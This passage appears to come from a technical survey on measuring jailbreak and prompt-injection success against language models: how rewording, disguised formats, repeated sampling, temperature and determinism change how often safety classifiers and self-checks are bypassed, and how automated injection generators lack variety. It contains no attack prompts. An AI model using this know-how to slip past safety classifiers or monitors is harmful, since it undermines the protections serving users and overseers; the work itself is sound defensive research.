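The two-level formula assumes that the attacker draws each variation afresh. Even an attacker who does this by rewording every input may not avoid the problem of copies. *Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows experimentally that the benefit of rewording depends on the defence.

The researchers attacked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, making 100 attempts on each, and an OpenAI model judged the answers. They separately varied whether the request appeared in plain form or in a published format that disguises it, and whether all 100 attempts used the same text or each had its own wording. They repeated the attacks against two defences. SAGE tells the model to assess a request before answering it, and LlamaGuard-3-8B is a separate classifier that blocks inputs it considers harmful.

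| Form of the request | Text across the 100 attempts | No defence | Self-check | Separate classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | The same | 52 | 7 | 5 |
| Plain | Random character changes | 89 | 3 | 16 |
| Plain | Paraphrased | 69 | not tested | 52 |
| Disguised | The same | 95 | 67 | 13 |
| Disguised | Paraphrased | 99 | 74 | 57 |

With the disguise in place, rewording raised the number of cases broken at least once against the classifier from 13 to 57 out of 100, an increase of 44 (95% interval 34 to 54). Against the self-check, the disguise alone raised the number from 7 to 67, and adding rewording raised it only to 74, an increase of 7 (95% interval −2 to 16). When Zhang and colleagues corrected an error in their disguise and repeated the measurement that had given 67, two runs gave 61 and 59, so an increase of 7 is about as large as the difference between runs.

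If only answers with operationally useful detail count as failures, the 67 falls to 24.

The two defences looked almost equally strong against a single attempt. One disguised input got a harmful answer 4.7% of the time with the self-check and 5.1% with the classifier. After 100 identical attempts, the self-check had failed in 67 cases and the classifier in 13. The 100 copies were equivalent to about 23 independent attempts against the self-check and fewer than 3 against the classifier.

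This happens because the classifier nearly always reached the same verdict when it read the same text 100 times. All 100 copies passed in 10 cases, none passed in 86, and some passed in the other 4. This is close to the opening example, in which an input always works or never does. The self-check, by contrast, is part of the answer that the model samples, so every copy gets a new verdict.

### Distinct strings and distinct probes

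Zhang and colleagues propose that the number of attempts matters less than the number of independent probes that reach a defence's decision boundary, the line between inputs it blocks and inputs it lets through. If a classifier always treats the same text the same way, 100 copies of one text count as a single probe, while 100 different texts can count as up to 100.

They tested this with two sets of 100 attempts per case, one made by randomly changing characters and the other by having a language model paraphrase the request. Nearly all the texts in both sets were distinct. The researchers sent both sets to LlamaGuard-3-8B and WildGuard, another open classifier. The table also includes the disguised input that they sent 100 times unchanged. The last column applies the N_eff formula to the event that the classifier lets the input through.

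| Classifier | 100 attempts on each case | Attempts let through | Cases with at least one let through | N_eff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | One disguised input, repeated | 60.0% | 60 | 1.0 |
| WildGuard | Character changes | 44.7% | 93 | 4.5 |
| WildGuard | Paraphrases | 10.6% | 67 | 9.9 |
| LlamaGuard-3 | One disguised input, repeated | 13.2% | 14 | 1.1 |
| LlamaGuard-3 | Character changes | 2.6% | 53 | 29 |
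| LlamaGuard-3 | Paraphrases | 30.6% | 86 | 5.4 |

The repeated input was worth about one attempt against each classifier. Among the distinct texts, character changes got past WildGuard in more cases than paraphrases did (93 to 67), but paraphrases got past LlamaGuard-3 in more cases (86 to 53). Zhang and colleagues had predicted that paraphrases would do better against both. They conclude that a new text is a new probe only if it changes a feature that the particular classifier responds to.

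The researchers standardised the text before passing it to WildGuard but not before passing it to LlamaGuard-3, so the reversal may be due to that step as well as to the classifiers. N_eff also falls when some requests are easier to get past a classifier than others, so its values for the varied texts do not count distinct probes. An attack with a higher N_eff is not necessarily stronger. Against LlamaGuard-3, 100 paraphrases were equivalent to only 5.4 independent attempts, yet they got through in the most cases because each had a much better chance.

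The team also predicted that a classifier's protection would stay constant however many times an attacker repeated one input, but it weakened. The ratio of cases broken with WildGuard to cases broken without it rose from 0.53 at one attempt to 0.61 at a hundred for the repeated input, and from 0.56 to 0.88 for the character changes. Copies of an input that passes the classifier still get new answers from the model behind it, and one of those answers may be harmful even if the first was not. Attempts that are copies at one stage of a system can therefore still be fresh tries at the next.

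To succeed, an attempt must get past the classifier and also produce a harmful answer. Character changes got past LlamaGuard-3 in 53 cases but produced a harmful answer in only 16 of them. The repeated disguised input got past it in 14 cases and produced a harmful answer in 13 of them.

### Thousands of successful attacks, few techniques

Automated attackers can produce many inputs that all use the same technique. Developers often use these attackers to find prompt injections that work against an AI agent, then train the agent to resist them. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined whether a larger collection of these injections gives a better defence.

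The researchers ran two published tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Both tools are language models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for successful attacks. Over 560 tasks, PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% and yielded 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and yielded 4,282. The researchers then trained one copy of the agent on each collection, also by reinforcement learning, and tested both copies with three attacks new to them. The most successful of the three hijacked the PISmith-trained copy on 47.5% of the test tasks and the RL-Hammer-trained copy on 27.5%.

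Zorz (2026) points out in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, an article about the work, that these percentages represent 19 and 11 tasks out of 40. The researchers chose those 40 because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against the unprotected model, so the percentages describe tasks known to be vulnerable.

The larger collection also gave the worse result in two of the other three comparisons, which used a second model, a second training method or both. But the gap in each of those three was only one or two tasks. Even the gap of eight tasks is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level if we treat the two results as independent samples. The experiment is better evidence that a large collection does not guarantee a strong defence than that a larger one weakens it.

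The researchers attribute the result partly to repetition. Rewarding a tool for every success gives it little incentive to find a second technique once the first works on many tasks. Both tools include a check meant to encourage variety, but neither measures variety in technique. PISmith's rewards randomness in word choice, and RL-Hammer's rewards differences between texts. RL-Hammer's developers reported that the tool satisfied their check by changing capitalization and wording or by adding irrelevant text, while keeping the same technique.

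To measure variety of technique, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each successful injection worked, then built a dictionary of recurring techniques from the descriptions. Another model scored, from 0 to 1, how well the dictionary explained a set of unseen attacks. If a tool keeps finding new techniques, the score should rise as the tool's collection grows. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at around 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on a Llama model. PISmith's score stayed flat or declined after the first 50 of 250 training steps.

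The two-level formula also covers this kind of copying, with techniques in place of variations and wordings in place of completions. Suppose one technique in 20 works against a system, and a working technique succeeds with 20% of its wordings, so a randomly chosen attempt succeeds 1% of the time. If an attacker sends 1,000 different texts built on 5 techniques, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 22.6%. If each text used a different technique, the chance would be over 99.9%.

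He and colleagues then built a tool that earns an extra reward for a successful attack that the dictionary explains poorly. The tool's score on the unseen attacks reached about 0.60 on Qwen3-4B and 0.77 on the Llama model. Agents trained on its collections had the lowest worst-case hijack rates in all four comparisons: 20.0% and 2.5% on Qwen3-4B, and 10.0% and 5.0% on the Llama model.

This tool's collection for Qwen3-4B was also the largest of the three, with 8,299 injections, so a large collection did no harm when its techniques varied. The researchers caution that the tools also differed in how they sampled attacks, so variety may not explain the whole improvement. The unseen attacks used for the variety score came from one of the three attacks in the final test, so the score and the hijack rates are not fully independent evidence.

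The paraphrases in Zhang and colleagues' experiment show a similar pattern, even though they were written without any reward for success. A language model wrote 100 rewordings of each request, at least 88 of them distinct. Against the two classifiers, the 100 rewordings were equivalent to only 5 to 10 independent attempts, although differences between requests account for part of that shortfall.

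### Finding and removing copies

Near-copies distort a benchmark's single-attempt success rate. If a set of 100 attacks contains 50 rewordings of one technique, all of which work, and 50 attacks that use different techniques, of which 5 work, the success rate is 55%. If the benchmark keeps only one of the rewordings, 6 of the remaining 51 attacks work, and the rate drops to 12%. The system is no safer, and an attacker who tries every attack breaks it either way.

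The simplest way to remove duplicates is to put all the texts into a standard form and delete exact matches. Zhang and colleagues tried this on the character changes by converting unusual characters to ordinary ones, ignoring capitalisation and collapsing extra spaces. Every case still had 100 distinct texts, because the changes also scrambled letters, which standardising does not undo.

A second method compares texts by their shared word sequences or by embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent what a text is about. He and colleagues argue that details such as email addresses and account numbers dominate these comparisons. Two injections that use the same technique for different tasks can therefore look unrelated.

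Their dictionary describes each technique without the task details. It merges two entries when the similarity of their descriptions exceeds a set threshold, and it can split one injection into several techniques. The number of techniques depends on that threshold and on a language model's explanation of why each attack worked, so another team could get a different count from the same collection.

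Checking the answers for copies also helps. Zhang and colleagues found that in some of their earlier tests, 100 attempts were one attempt repeated, because the input never changed and the model's settings left almost no randomness in its answers. Each answer looked normal on its own. They recommend reporting the number of distinct answers per case divided by the number of attempts, which was between 0.97 and 1.00 in their main tests after they fixed the problem. A low value can be harmless, because a classifier that blocks an attempt returns the same refusal every time.

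All of these methods judge similarity by text. For estimating risk, two attacks are copies to the extent that they succeed and fail together, and the classifier results show that this can differ between defences. Removing the duplicates that matter against one system could therefore leave a benchmark with duplicates that matter against another. Where records of repeated tests exist, the pairwise correlation between outcomes measures the overlap directly, and the Kish formula converts it into a number of independent observations.

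## Systems that answer the same way every time

An attacker who resends the same input is relying on chance to produce a different answer. Some systems give the same answer every time, or nearly every time, so sending them 100 copies of an input may amount to a single attempt.

### How a model samples an answer

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score z. The sampling program converts the scores into probabilities proportional to e^(z/T), where T is the temperature, and picks a token at random using those probabilities. A token with probability q at temperature 1 therefore has probability proportional to q^(1/T) at temperature T.

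Suppose that a model's reply to a harmful request depends entirely on its first token, and that at temperature 1 the model refuses with probability 99% and complies with probability 1%. Temperature 0.5 squares both probabilities and rescales them to add up to 100%, which leaves a 0.01% chance of complying. At temperature 1.5 the chance is 4.5%. An attacker who repeats the request has an even chance of succeeding within 16 attempts at temperature 1.5, 69 at temperature 1 and about 6,800 at temperature 0.5, but never succeeds at temperature 0 because the model always refuses.

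Lowering the temperature helps here only because refusal was the more likely reply. If the model complied 60% of the time at temperature 1, it would comply 69% of the time at 0.5 and every time at 0.

### How truncation turns a small chance into zero

Many systems also discard unlikely tokens before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens. Top-p sampling adds tokens from most to least likely until their combined probability reaches p, a threshold unrelated to an attacker's p. Both methods give every discarded token a probability of exactly zero.

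In the example, top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.9 keeps only the refusing token, which has 99% of the probability. The attacker's chance on this input drops from 1% to zero, so the formula, which requires p to be above zero, no longer applies. Top-k sampling with k = 40 would change nothing, because the complying token is the second most likely.

Truncation applies to each token, not to the whole answer, so a harmful answer can be extremely improbable overall and still survive if each of its tokens is fairly likely given the ones before it. An answer can also begin with a refusal and still be harmful. When Zhang and colleagues attacked Qwen2.5-7B behind a self-check, 31% of the successful answers opened with a refusal and then completed the task. Nguyen and colleagues still found successes under truncation when they sampled 100 answers per request from Llama 2 with a top-k of 40 and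 a top-p of 0.9.

A test that uses truncated sampling can measure a success rate of zero for an attack that could work on the public version of the system, if that version lets users change the sampling settings.

### Fixed seeds and stored answers

Sampling programs get their randomness from a generator that turns a starting number, the seed, into a random-looking sequence. The same seed, input and arithmetic produce the same answer even at a high temperature. Testers often fix the seed so that others can reproduce their results, but if they reuse one seed for every attempt on an input, they get the same answer each time. Nguyen and colleagues list a seed of 0 among their settings, but their 100 answers to each request can't all have been copies, because some requests that failed with a single answer succeeded at least once in 100.

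A service may also store its answers and return the stored one when the same input arrives again, which makes the temperature irrelevant. If the service looks only for exact matches, adding a space to the input may be enough to get a new answer. Prompt caching stores only the model's processing of the input, so the model still samples a new answer each time.

If the input is fixed and the system is fully deterministic, P_N equals P_1 for every N, and N_eff is 1. Changing the wording can still change the result, as it can with a fixed classifier.

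### Why temperature 0 still varies

In practice, two identical requests at temperature 0 may get different answers. Computers store numbers with limited digits and round after each operation, so the result of a sum can depend on its order. In the most common format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. A server usually processes requests from many users in batches, and the size of a batch can change how the hardware splits up and orders its sums. The same input can then produce slightly different token scores depending on what other users are sending. If two tokens are almost tied, this difference can change which one scores higher, and the rest of the answer may diverge.

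Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) measured the variation on a commercial service. They sent 20 harmless prompts, covering facts, mathematics, code, creative writing and reasoning, to two Anthropic models ten times each at temperature 0. The exact-match rate was 98.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and it varied with the prompt. They did not use harmful requests, which would have breached the provider's terms, so they could not measure how often a refusal would turn into a harmful answer.

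This variation is a poor substitute for sampling. Rounding errors can change which of several nearly tied tokens the model picks, but they can't overturn a lead of 99% to 1%. In the opening example, an attacker at temperature 1 succeeds about once in 100 attempts, whereas an attacker who relies on rounding errors at temperature 0 never succeeds. Two answers can differ in every sentence and still both be refusals. Attempts sent at about the same time may also share server conditions, so they shouldn't be assumed independent, and a success rate measured this way may depend on how busy the server was.

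### One hundred attempts that were one

The copies that Zhang and colleagues found in their own earlier tests arose in this way. While preparing a larger experiment, they checked for the first time how many distinct inputs their disguised attack had sent for each request, and found only one. The disguise always turned a given request into the same text, and the model ran at temperature 0 with a fixed seed, so the 100 stored answers for each request differed only because of batching.

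Each stored answer was a real answer from the model, so the single-attempt success rates were valid. The success rates for 100 attempts were not, because they measured whether server noise had ever produced a success, which is not how an attacker would search. The researchers then audited 95 sets of stored results and found the defect in every set whose attack always produced the same text. These included 6 of the 18 sets in the latest round and matching sets from three earlier rounds.

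To fix the tests, they raised the model's temperature to 1 and reran all 18 sets. Raising it only for the disguised attack would have fixed the defect, but the two attacks they were comparing would then have run at different temperatures.

Their check counts the distinct answers to each request, takes the median over all requests and divides it by N. A value near 1/N would suggest that the attempts are copies, but they recommend treating a low value as a warning, not an error. A strong classifier that returns one standard refusal scores low, as does a model that refuses everything in much the same words. In one later experiment, the value fell to 0.79 because the defence pushed the model towards a standard refusal. An automatic rule that rejected low values would therefore discard results from some of the strongest defences.

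A high value can also mislead, because the check compares whole texts. A set of 100 refusals that differ by one word each scores a perfect 1. Long answers at temperature 1 are nearly always distinct, even when the model is practically certain to refuse. Testers can partly fill this gap by also counting distinct inputs, which is how the researchers discovered the defect.

### Removing the randomness from a defence

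The same team then used temperature to find out where a repeated attacker's successes come from. They sent the disguised version of each of 100 requests 100 times, with the models at temperature 1 and again at temperature 0. They ran this without a defence and with several defences that differ in who decides whether a request is harmful:

- SAGE, the self-check from the earlier experiment, makes the model assess the request and answer it in a single piece of writing.
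- LLM Self Defense makes the same model review its finished answer in a second step.
- SelfDefend asks a separate model, which always runs at temperature 0.

The table gives the number of requests broken at least once in 100 attempts, at temperature 1 and then at temperature 0.

| Model | No defence | SAGE | LLM Self Defense | SelfDefend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96 → 83 | 59 → 16 | 88 → 43 | 21 → 13 |
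| Gemma-2-9B | 97 → 74 | 12 → 0 | 58 → 31 | 21 → 17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98 → 86 | 17 → 1 | 97 → 77 | 20 → 16 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 95 → 81 | 25 → 14 | not tested | 18 → 15 |

On Llama-3.1-8B, lowering the temperature to 0 cut the number of broken requests by 14% without a defence and by 73% with SAGE, a difference of 59 percentage points. The difference was 76 points on Gemma, 82 on Qwen and 29 on the larger Llama. With SelfDefend instead of SAGE, it was 25 points on Llama-3.1-8B and between −5 and 8 on the other three models.

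SAGE was so sensitive because each new attempt gives the attacker another chance at both a mistaken verdict and a harmful answer. Suppose a defence stops 95% of attempts, and an attempt that gets through yields a harmful answer half the time. A single attempt then succeeds with probability 2.5%. If the defence makes a fresh random decision every time, 100 copies of one input succeed at least once with probability 92%. If it always makes the same decision about the same input, that probability is only about 5%.

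The results for Gemma show how a single-attempt rate can hide this. SAGE stopped 99.8% of individual attempts, but an attacker with 100 attempts per request still got through on 12 of 100 requests. LlamaGuard-3, a standalone classifier, stopped 95.6% of attempts, and the attacker got through on 10 requests. This difference is too small to rank the two defences, but SAGE's much better single-attempt rate gave it no visible advantage against an attacker with 100 attempts.

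An intermediate temperature had a smaller effect. In the earlier run with SAGE on Llama-3.1-8B, 100 attempts at temperature 1 broke 67 requests and were equivalent to about 23 independent attempts. At temperature 0.5, they broke 55 and were equivalent to about 16. The lower temperature made the attempts more alike, but a single attempt succeeded about as often (4.8% of the time against 4.7%).

However, temperature changes more than the randomness. On undefended Qwen, a single attempt at temperature 1 succeeded about 52% of the time. If the 100 attempts at temperature 0 were exact copies, a single attempt at that temperature must have succeeded on 86% of requests. Either the model's most likely answer was harmful more often than an answer sampled at temperature 1, or server noise gave the attacker extra chances. The published totals are not enough to tell which. Zhang and colleagues therefore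 describe their figures as sensitivity to temperature, not as a clean measurement of the randomness that a defence adds.

They also do not claim that a fixed verdict leaks nothing, which SelfDefend's 25 points on Llama-3.1-8B would contradict. They see no trend with model size in the results for SAGE. On the 70-billion-parameter model, the gap between SAGE and SelfDefend was 27 points, with an interval from −7 to 60, so it is unclear which ranks higher there. They argue that the experiment does more than confirm a definition, because although SelfDefend's verdict can't respond to the other model's temperature by design, the design doesn't predict the size of the effect. With SAGE, the extra fall was 1.9 to 6.8 times as large as the fall for the undefended model.

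They recommend separating the screening from the answering and making the screening deterministic. They did not measure how this affects computing use, delay or refusals of harmless requests. They also tried a simpler repair to SAGE, requiring the model to end its assessment with an explicit verdict, but the number of broken requests rose on all four models, from 22 to 86 on Qwen.

### Predicting success at another temperature

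A developer who has tested a system at one temperature may want to know its success rate at another. *Escaping Alignment* offers a formula for this, which follows from Biroli's expression for the success probability of one variation, e^(−α) × e^(−η/T). The temperature affects only the second factor. If p(1) is the success probability at temperature 1, the probability at temperature T is

p(T) = e^(−α(1 − 1/T)) × p(1)^(1/T).

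If c stands for e^(−α), the ceiling on the success rate of every variation of a case, the formula simplifies to p(T) = c × (p(1)/c)^(1/T). It divides the success rate at T = 1 by the ceiling, raises the result to the power 1/T, and multiplies by the ceiling.

For a typical case on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the fitted ceiling is about 16%. With that ceiling, a variation that works 1% of the time at temperature 1 should work 0.06% of the time at temperature 0.5 and 2.5% at 1.5. The probability of at least one success in 100 completions would be 6% at temperature 0.5, 63% at 1 and 92% at 1.5. A simpler law without the ceiling, p(1)^(1/T), gives single-completion rates of 0.01% at temperature 0.5 and 4.6% at 1.5, so it exaggerates the effect of temperature in both directions.

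Biroli fitted the ceilings to data from temperature 1 and predicted the results at 0.5, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.5, using 100 requests and the same random variations throughout. The error was 3.7 to 7.5 times smaller than the simpler law's at all four temperatures. This comparison shows that the ceiling matters but not how large the remaining error is, and it covered only one small model.

He also adjusted the random noise in the inputs to make success more or less likely. The adjustment changed the logarithm of the success rate about 1.3 times as much at temperature 0.5 as at temperature 1, whereas a strict 1/T dependence would make the change twice as large.

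The formula does not extend to temperature 0. As T approaches 0, the success probability it gives for nearly every variation falls to zero, because it cannot represent an input whose most likely answer is harmful. But at temperature 0, Zhang and colleagues' disguised inputs succeeded on 74 to 86 of 100 requests against undefended models.

### An attack that worked once may fail when repeated

Where answers do vary, one success is weak evidence that an input works reliably. Suppose that one wording in 100 succeeds half of the time and the other 99 succeed 1% of the time. If an attacker tries random wordings until one succeeds, there is a 34% chance that it is the one that works half of the time, and a 17% chance that it will work again. If it does work again, its chance of working a third time is 48%.

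Monteuuis and colleagues tested such a filter on four published attacks against open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Attack methods usually accept an input after a single success. The filter accepted an input only after ten successes in a row, each with a different seed. In a later test that also required ten harmful verdicts in a row, the filtered inputs had a success rate 12 to 30 percentage points higher than inputs accepted after one success.

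When the attack method had accepted inputs after one success, requiring ten harmful verdicts instead of one lowered the reported success rate by 12 to 24 points in all 11 combinations of attack, model and judge. The drop disappeared when the judge ran at temperature 0, and the researchers attribute it entirely to randomness in the judge. Changing the attacked model's temperature during the later test moved the rates by at most 18 points, in no consistent direction. The results are therefore stronger evidence that published success rates are unreliable than that a model's response to the same attack varies. The precision of the results is hard to assess because the main text mentions an evaluation set of ten prompts, while an appendix calculates intervals from 1,000.

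Whether repeatability matters depends on what the attacker wants. Someone who needs one harmful answer cares only about the chance of at least one success. Someone who wants to sell an attack or build it into a program needs it to work most of the time. If an input succeeds with probability p, it succeeds k times in a row with probability p^k. Averaged over many inputs, this falls as k grows and levels off at the share of inputs that never fail. On a deterministic system, that share includes every input that works at all.

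### What low randomness buys a defender

An attacker gains almost nothing by resending the same input to a system with little randomness. To get a new result, the attacker has to change the input, and the provider can watch for a stream of altered requests. Low randomness also prevents failures that occur only when the model happens to pick an unlikely token. A service with millions of users would otherwise see such failures regularly, even without an attacker.

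Determinism doesn't lower p for an attacker who changes the input. If every input fails 1% of the time on one system, and 1% of inputs fail every time on another, an attacker who sends 100 independently chosen inputs has a 63% chance of at least one success against either. But a successful input works again only about 1% of the time on the random system, while on the deterministic one it works every time, for anyone who has a copy. The developer of the deterministic system can, however, reproduce the failure exactly and confirm with one attempt that a fix has worked on that input.

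Low randomness also reduces the number of independent tries in a test. At temperature 0, none of 10,000 attempts against SAGE on Gemma succeeded on any of the 100 requests. Since the attack sent one fixed input per request, those attempts amount to roughly 100 independent tries, one for each request.

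## Cases where no attempt has succeeded

When many attempts on a case have all failed, the case may have a rare flaw that enough further attempts would find, or it may have no flaw, and then no number of attempts will break it. The attacker's success rate over a very large number of attempts depends mostly on how common flawless cases are.

### Where the success curve levels off

Suppose that p is exactly zero in a share π of the cases (π stands for a proportion here, not for 3.14) and above zero in the rest. The flawless cases add nothing to P_N at any budget. If attempts on each breakable case are independent, then

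P_N = (1 − π) × [1 − average of (1 − p)^N over the breakable cases].

In every breakable case 1 − p is below 1, so (1 − p)^N shrinks towards zero as N grows, and the average shrinks with it. P_N therefore rises towards 1 − π but never exceeds it. In one of the invented systems from the first section, 37% of cases have no flaw and each attempt on any other case succeeds with probability 7.5%. A billion attempts per case would break only 63% of that system's cases.

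The effective number of attempts levels off as well. Putting 1 − π in place of P_N in its definition gives

largest possible N_eff = ln(π) / ln(1 − P_1).

With π = 37% and P_1 = 4.7%, the effective number of independent attempts has a ceiling of about 21. The attacker reaches that ceiling within the first hundred attempts, and the rest of the billion attempts don't increase the effective number.

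How soon the curve flattens depends on the hardest breakable cases. If some of them have a p of 0.01%, P_N will still be rising at 10,000 attempts.

### Programs that may be perfect

Safety engineers have long had to assess programs that have never failed. Bev Littlewood and John Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems in Which One Channel Is "Possibly Perfect"*, treat such a program as one that may contain no relevant fault. A perfect program never fails on any demand, meaning any occasion when it has to act, such as an emergency that requires shutting down a reactor. The probability of perfection is an assessor's probability that the program is perfect. It differs from reliability, because a program that fails on one demand in a million is very reliable but still imperfect.

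Their system has two channels, either of which can bring it to a safe state. Channel A is complex, presumably has faults, and fails on a share p_A of demands. Channel B is simple enough that thorough analysis can support a claim that it is perfect, and p_B is the probability that this claim is wrong. The system fails only when both channels fail, and B can fail only if it is imperfect, so the system's failure probability is at most p_A × p_B. If A fails on one demand in 1,000 and B has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the probability that the system fails on a given demand is at most 1 in 100,000.

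Eckhardt and Lee showed that multiplying the failure probabilities of two fallible programs is wrong, because both tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Multiplying p_A by p_B is right here because whether B contains a fault does not depend on the input. The assessor's estimates of p_A and p_B can still be wrong together, for example if both rest on the same mistaken specification, and Littlewood and Rushby derive a cautious bound that allows for this. An AI agent could use the same structure, with a model that screens requests as channel A and a short permission check in ordinary code as channel B.

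Failure-free operation raises the probability of perfection by Bayes' rule. Let c be the probability of perfection before any testing, and suppose that an imperfect program fails on each demand with probability q. A perfect program passes n demands with certainty and an imperfect one passes them all with probability (1 − q)^n, so after n demands without a failure

probability of perfection = c / [c + (1 − c) × (1 − q)^n].

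The same calculation applies to a case in an attack test, with attempts in place of demands and p in place of q. The answer depends heavily on how large a flaw would be if one existed, which the assessor rarely knows. The table starts from c = 50% and compares three assumptions about this size. The middle one is the Beta distribution with α = 0.4 and β = 4 from Feng and colleagues' simulation.

| Attempts without a success | Any flaw has p = 1% | Size of a flaw follows the Beta distribution | Any flaw has p = one in a million |
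|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 73% | 79% | 50% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 90% | 50% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 96% | 50% |

Ten thousand failed attempts nearly rule out a flaw that 1% of attempts would trigger, but they provide almost no evidence against one that only one attempt in a million would trigger. An assessor who thinks any remaining flaw must be very hard to trigger will therefore hardly raise the probability of perfection after any feasible test. The evidence for perfection then has to come from analyzing the system, which is why Littlewood and Rushby's channel B has to be simple.

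### Can p be exactly zero for an AI system?

If the sampling program discards no tokens and the temperature is above zero, every token is possible at every step, so the model could in principle write any harmful text in response to any input. If writing such a text is enough to count as a failure, p is above zero in every case.

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) shows, within its mathematical framework, that if a model has any chance of producing a behaviour, some prompt triggers it, and longer prompts can do so with higher probability. Training that makes a behaviour rarer without removing it therefore does not make the model safe against adversarial prompts.

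The proof treats the model as a mixture of a well-behaved and an ill-behaved source of text, and the prompt as evidence about which one is producing the text. Suppose the ill-behaved source starts with a weight of one in a million, and each sentence of the prompt is twice as likely to come from it as from the well-behaved source. Each sentence then doubles the odds of the ill-behaved source, so after 20 sentences the two are about equally likely. If the starting weight were one in a trillion, this would take only 40 sentences. In this framework, if training makes a behaviour a million times rarer, an attacker needs only 20 more sentences.

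The theorem establishes that such a prompt exists, but p also depends on how likely an attacker is to send it. A real model may not respond to each sentence in the same steady way, and the necessary prompt can be longer than the input limit allows. The theorem also assumes that the model has some chance of showing the behaviour, so it doesn't apply when that chance is exactly zero.

Permission limits can make the chance of success exactly zero. A language model only writes text, and when an agent sends an email or deletes a file, a separate program reads the text and carries out the action. If that program has no function for moving money, and every other route is closed, no text will make the agent move money. An agent without a payment function may still be able to reach a bank's website if it can run arbitrary commands on a computer.

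Some rules that sound absolute are not limits of this kind. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a setting of the company's coding agent in which a classifier, instead of the user, approves or blocks each action. Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve sending code or secrets to outsiders, but it can only apply that rule if it recognises what an action does. When Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions, the improved classifier still missed 7% of them. Anthropic says that these attacks were unusually malicious and that the figure is not the miss rate on real traffic.

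Truncated sampling also produces probabilities of exactly zero, but only for a given input. Top-p sampling may discard a token after one wording of a request and keep it after another, so p over a whole attack distribution can still be positive.

Even a positive p can be too small to matter. If p is one in a trillion, an attacker needs about 693 billion independent attempts for an even chance of success, which would take 22 years at 1,000 attempts per second. The argument from sampling probabilities proves that p is above zero but not how large it is, so a claim that an attacker will succeed within a practical budget needs a measured success rate.

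### Why test records cannot separate zero from tiny

The table shows the success rate P_N for the invented system when the 37% of cases with no flaw keep a p of zero, and when they are instead very hard, with a p of one in 10,000 or one in a million.

| Budget (N) | p = 0 | p = one in 10,000 | p = one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 34.1% | 34.1% | 34.1% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 63.3% | 63.0% |
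| 1,000 | 63.0% | 66.5% | 63.0% |
| 10,000 | 63.0% | 86.4% | 63.4% |
| 1,000,000 | 63.0% | 100% | 86.4% |

With 100 attempts per case, no realistic number of cases would be enough to tell the three systems apart. With 1,000, the system with p = one in 10,000 begins to look different, but the results for the other two are still identical to one decimal place. A test with N attempts per case can't distinguish p = 0 from any p far below 1/N, because both almost always produce no successes.

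Statisticians call a model with a separate share of exact zeros zero-inflated. Fitting one to attack records is risky, because a cluster of very small success probabilities p looks the same as a share of zeros. If p follows a Beta distribution with α = 0.4 and β = 4, no case has a p of exactly zero, but 26% of cases are still unbroken after 100 attempts. A tester who assumed that all the other cases were equally breakable would conclude that about a quarter could not be broken. The estimate would drop to 11% after 1,000 attempts and to 4% after 10,000. If it measured a real share of zeros, it would stay the same as the number of attempts grew.

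Testers can also look at the cases that broke exactly once. Under the Beta distribution, about 10% of cases break exactly once in 100 attempts and 26% never break. In the invented system with real zeros, 0.2% break exactly once and 37% never break. A gap between the cases that never break and those that break frequently suggests two separate groups, while a smooth decline suggests that some of the unbroken cases are just very hard to break.

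A case that never fails under one attack may fail under another. For each of 100 requests, Zhang and colleagues sent 100 copies of one disguised text to Llama-3.1-8B, which was protected by a classifier. This attack worked on 13 requests. Varying the disguised text worked on 57, including at least 44 of the 87 on which identical copies never worked.

### The largest p that fits a run of failures

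A record without successes does set an upper limit on p. If n independent attempts each succeed with probability p, all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The conventional 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability drops to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For large n, the 95% upper bound on p is very close to −ln(0.05)/n, or about 2.996/n, which the rule of three rounds to 3/n. After 100 failures the bound is about 3%, and after 1,000 it is about 0.3%. Any p above the bound would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time. The true p could be far below the bound, and a p of zero fits the record best.

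In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli had two automated judges score the same answers, and they flagged 4.4% and 0.3% as unsafe. Under the stricter labels, up to 43 of the 400 requests were never broken in up to 10,000 attempts each. By the rule of three, a request that withstands 10,000 independent attempts has a p below 0.03%. For one of his two main models, Biroli's fitted law predicts that the attack would need about 20,000 attempts to break the hardest request. A test with a few times as many attempts could check this.

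Biroli treated the unbroken requests as censored observations instead of setting their p to zero. Each one enters the fit as the probability of seeing no success at all, so the fit uses only the fact that p was too small to produce one. Ignoring the hardest requests would have made the models look weaker. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, *Escaping Alignment* reports that ignoring them lowers the average barrier from 2.75 to 2.05. On Biroli's scale, that doubles the typical p from 6.4% to 12.9%.

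An unbroken request may also have drawn a harmful answer that the judges missed. When people reviewed a sample of the answers, they considered 3% of those that both judges had passed to be harmful (95% interval 1% to 9%). If that share applied to the 43 requests, most of them would have drawn many harmful answers.

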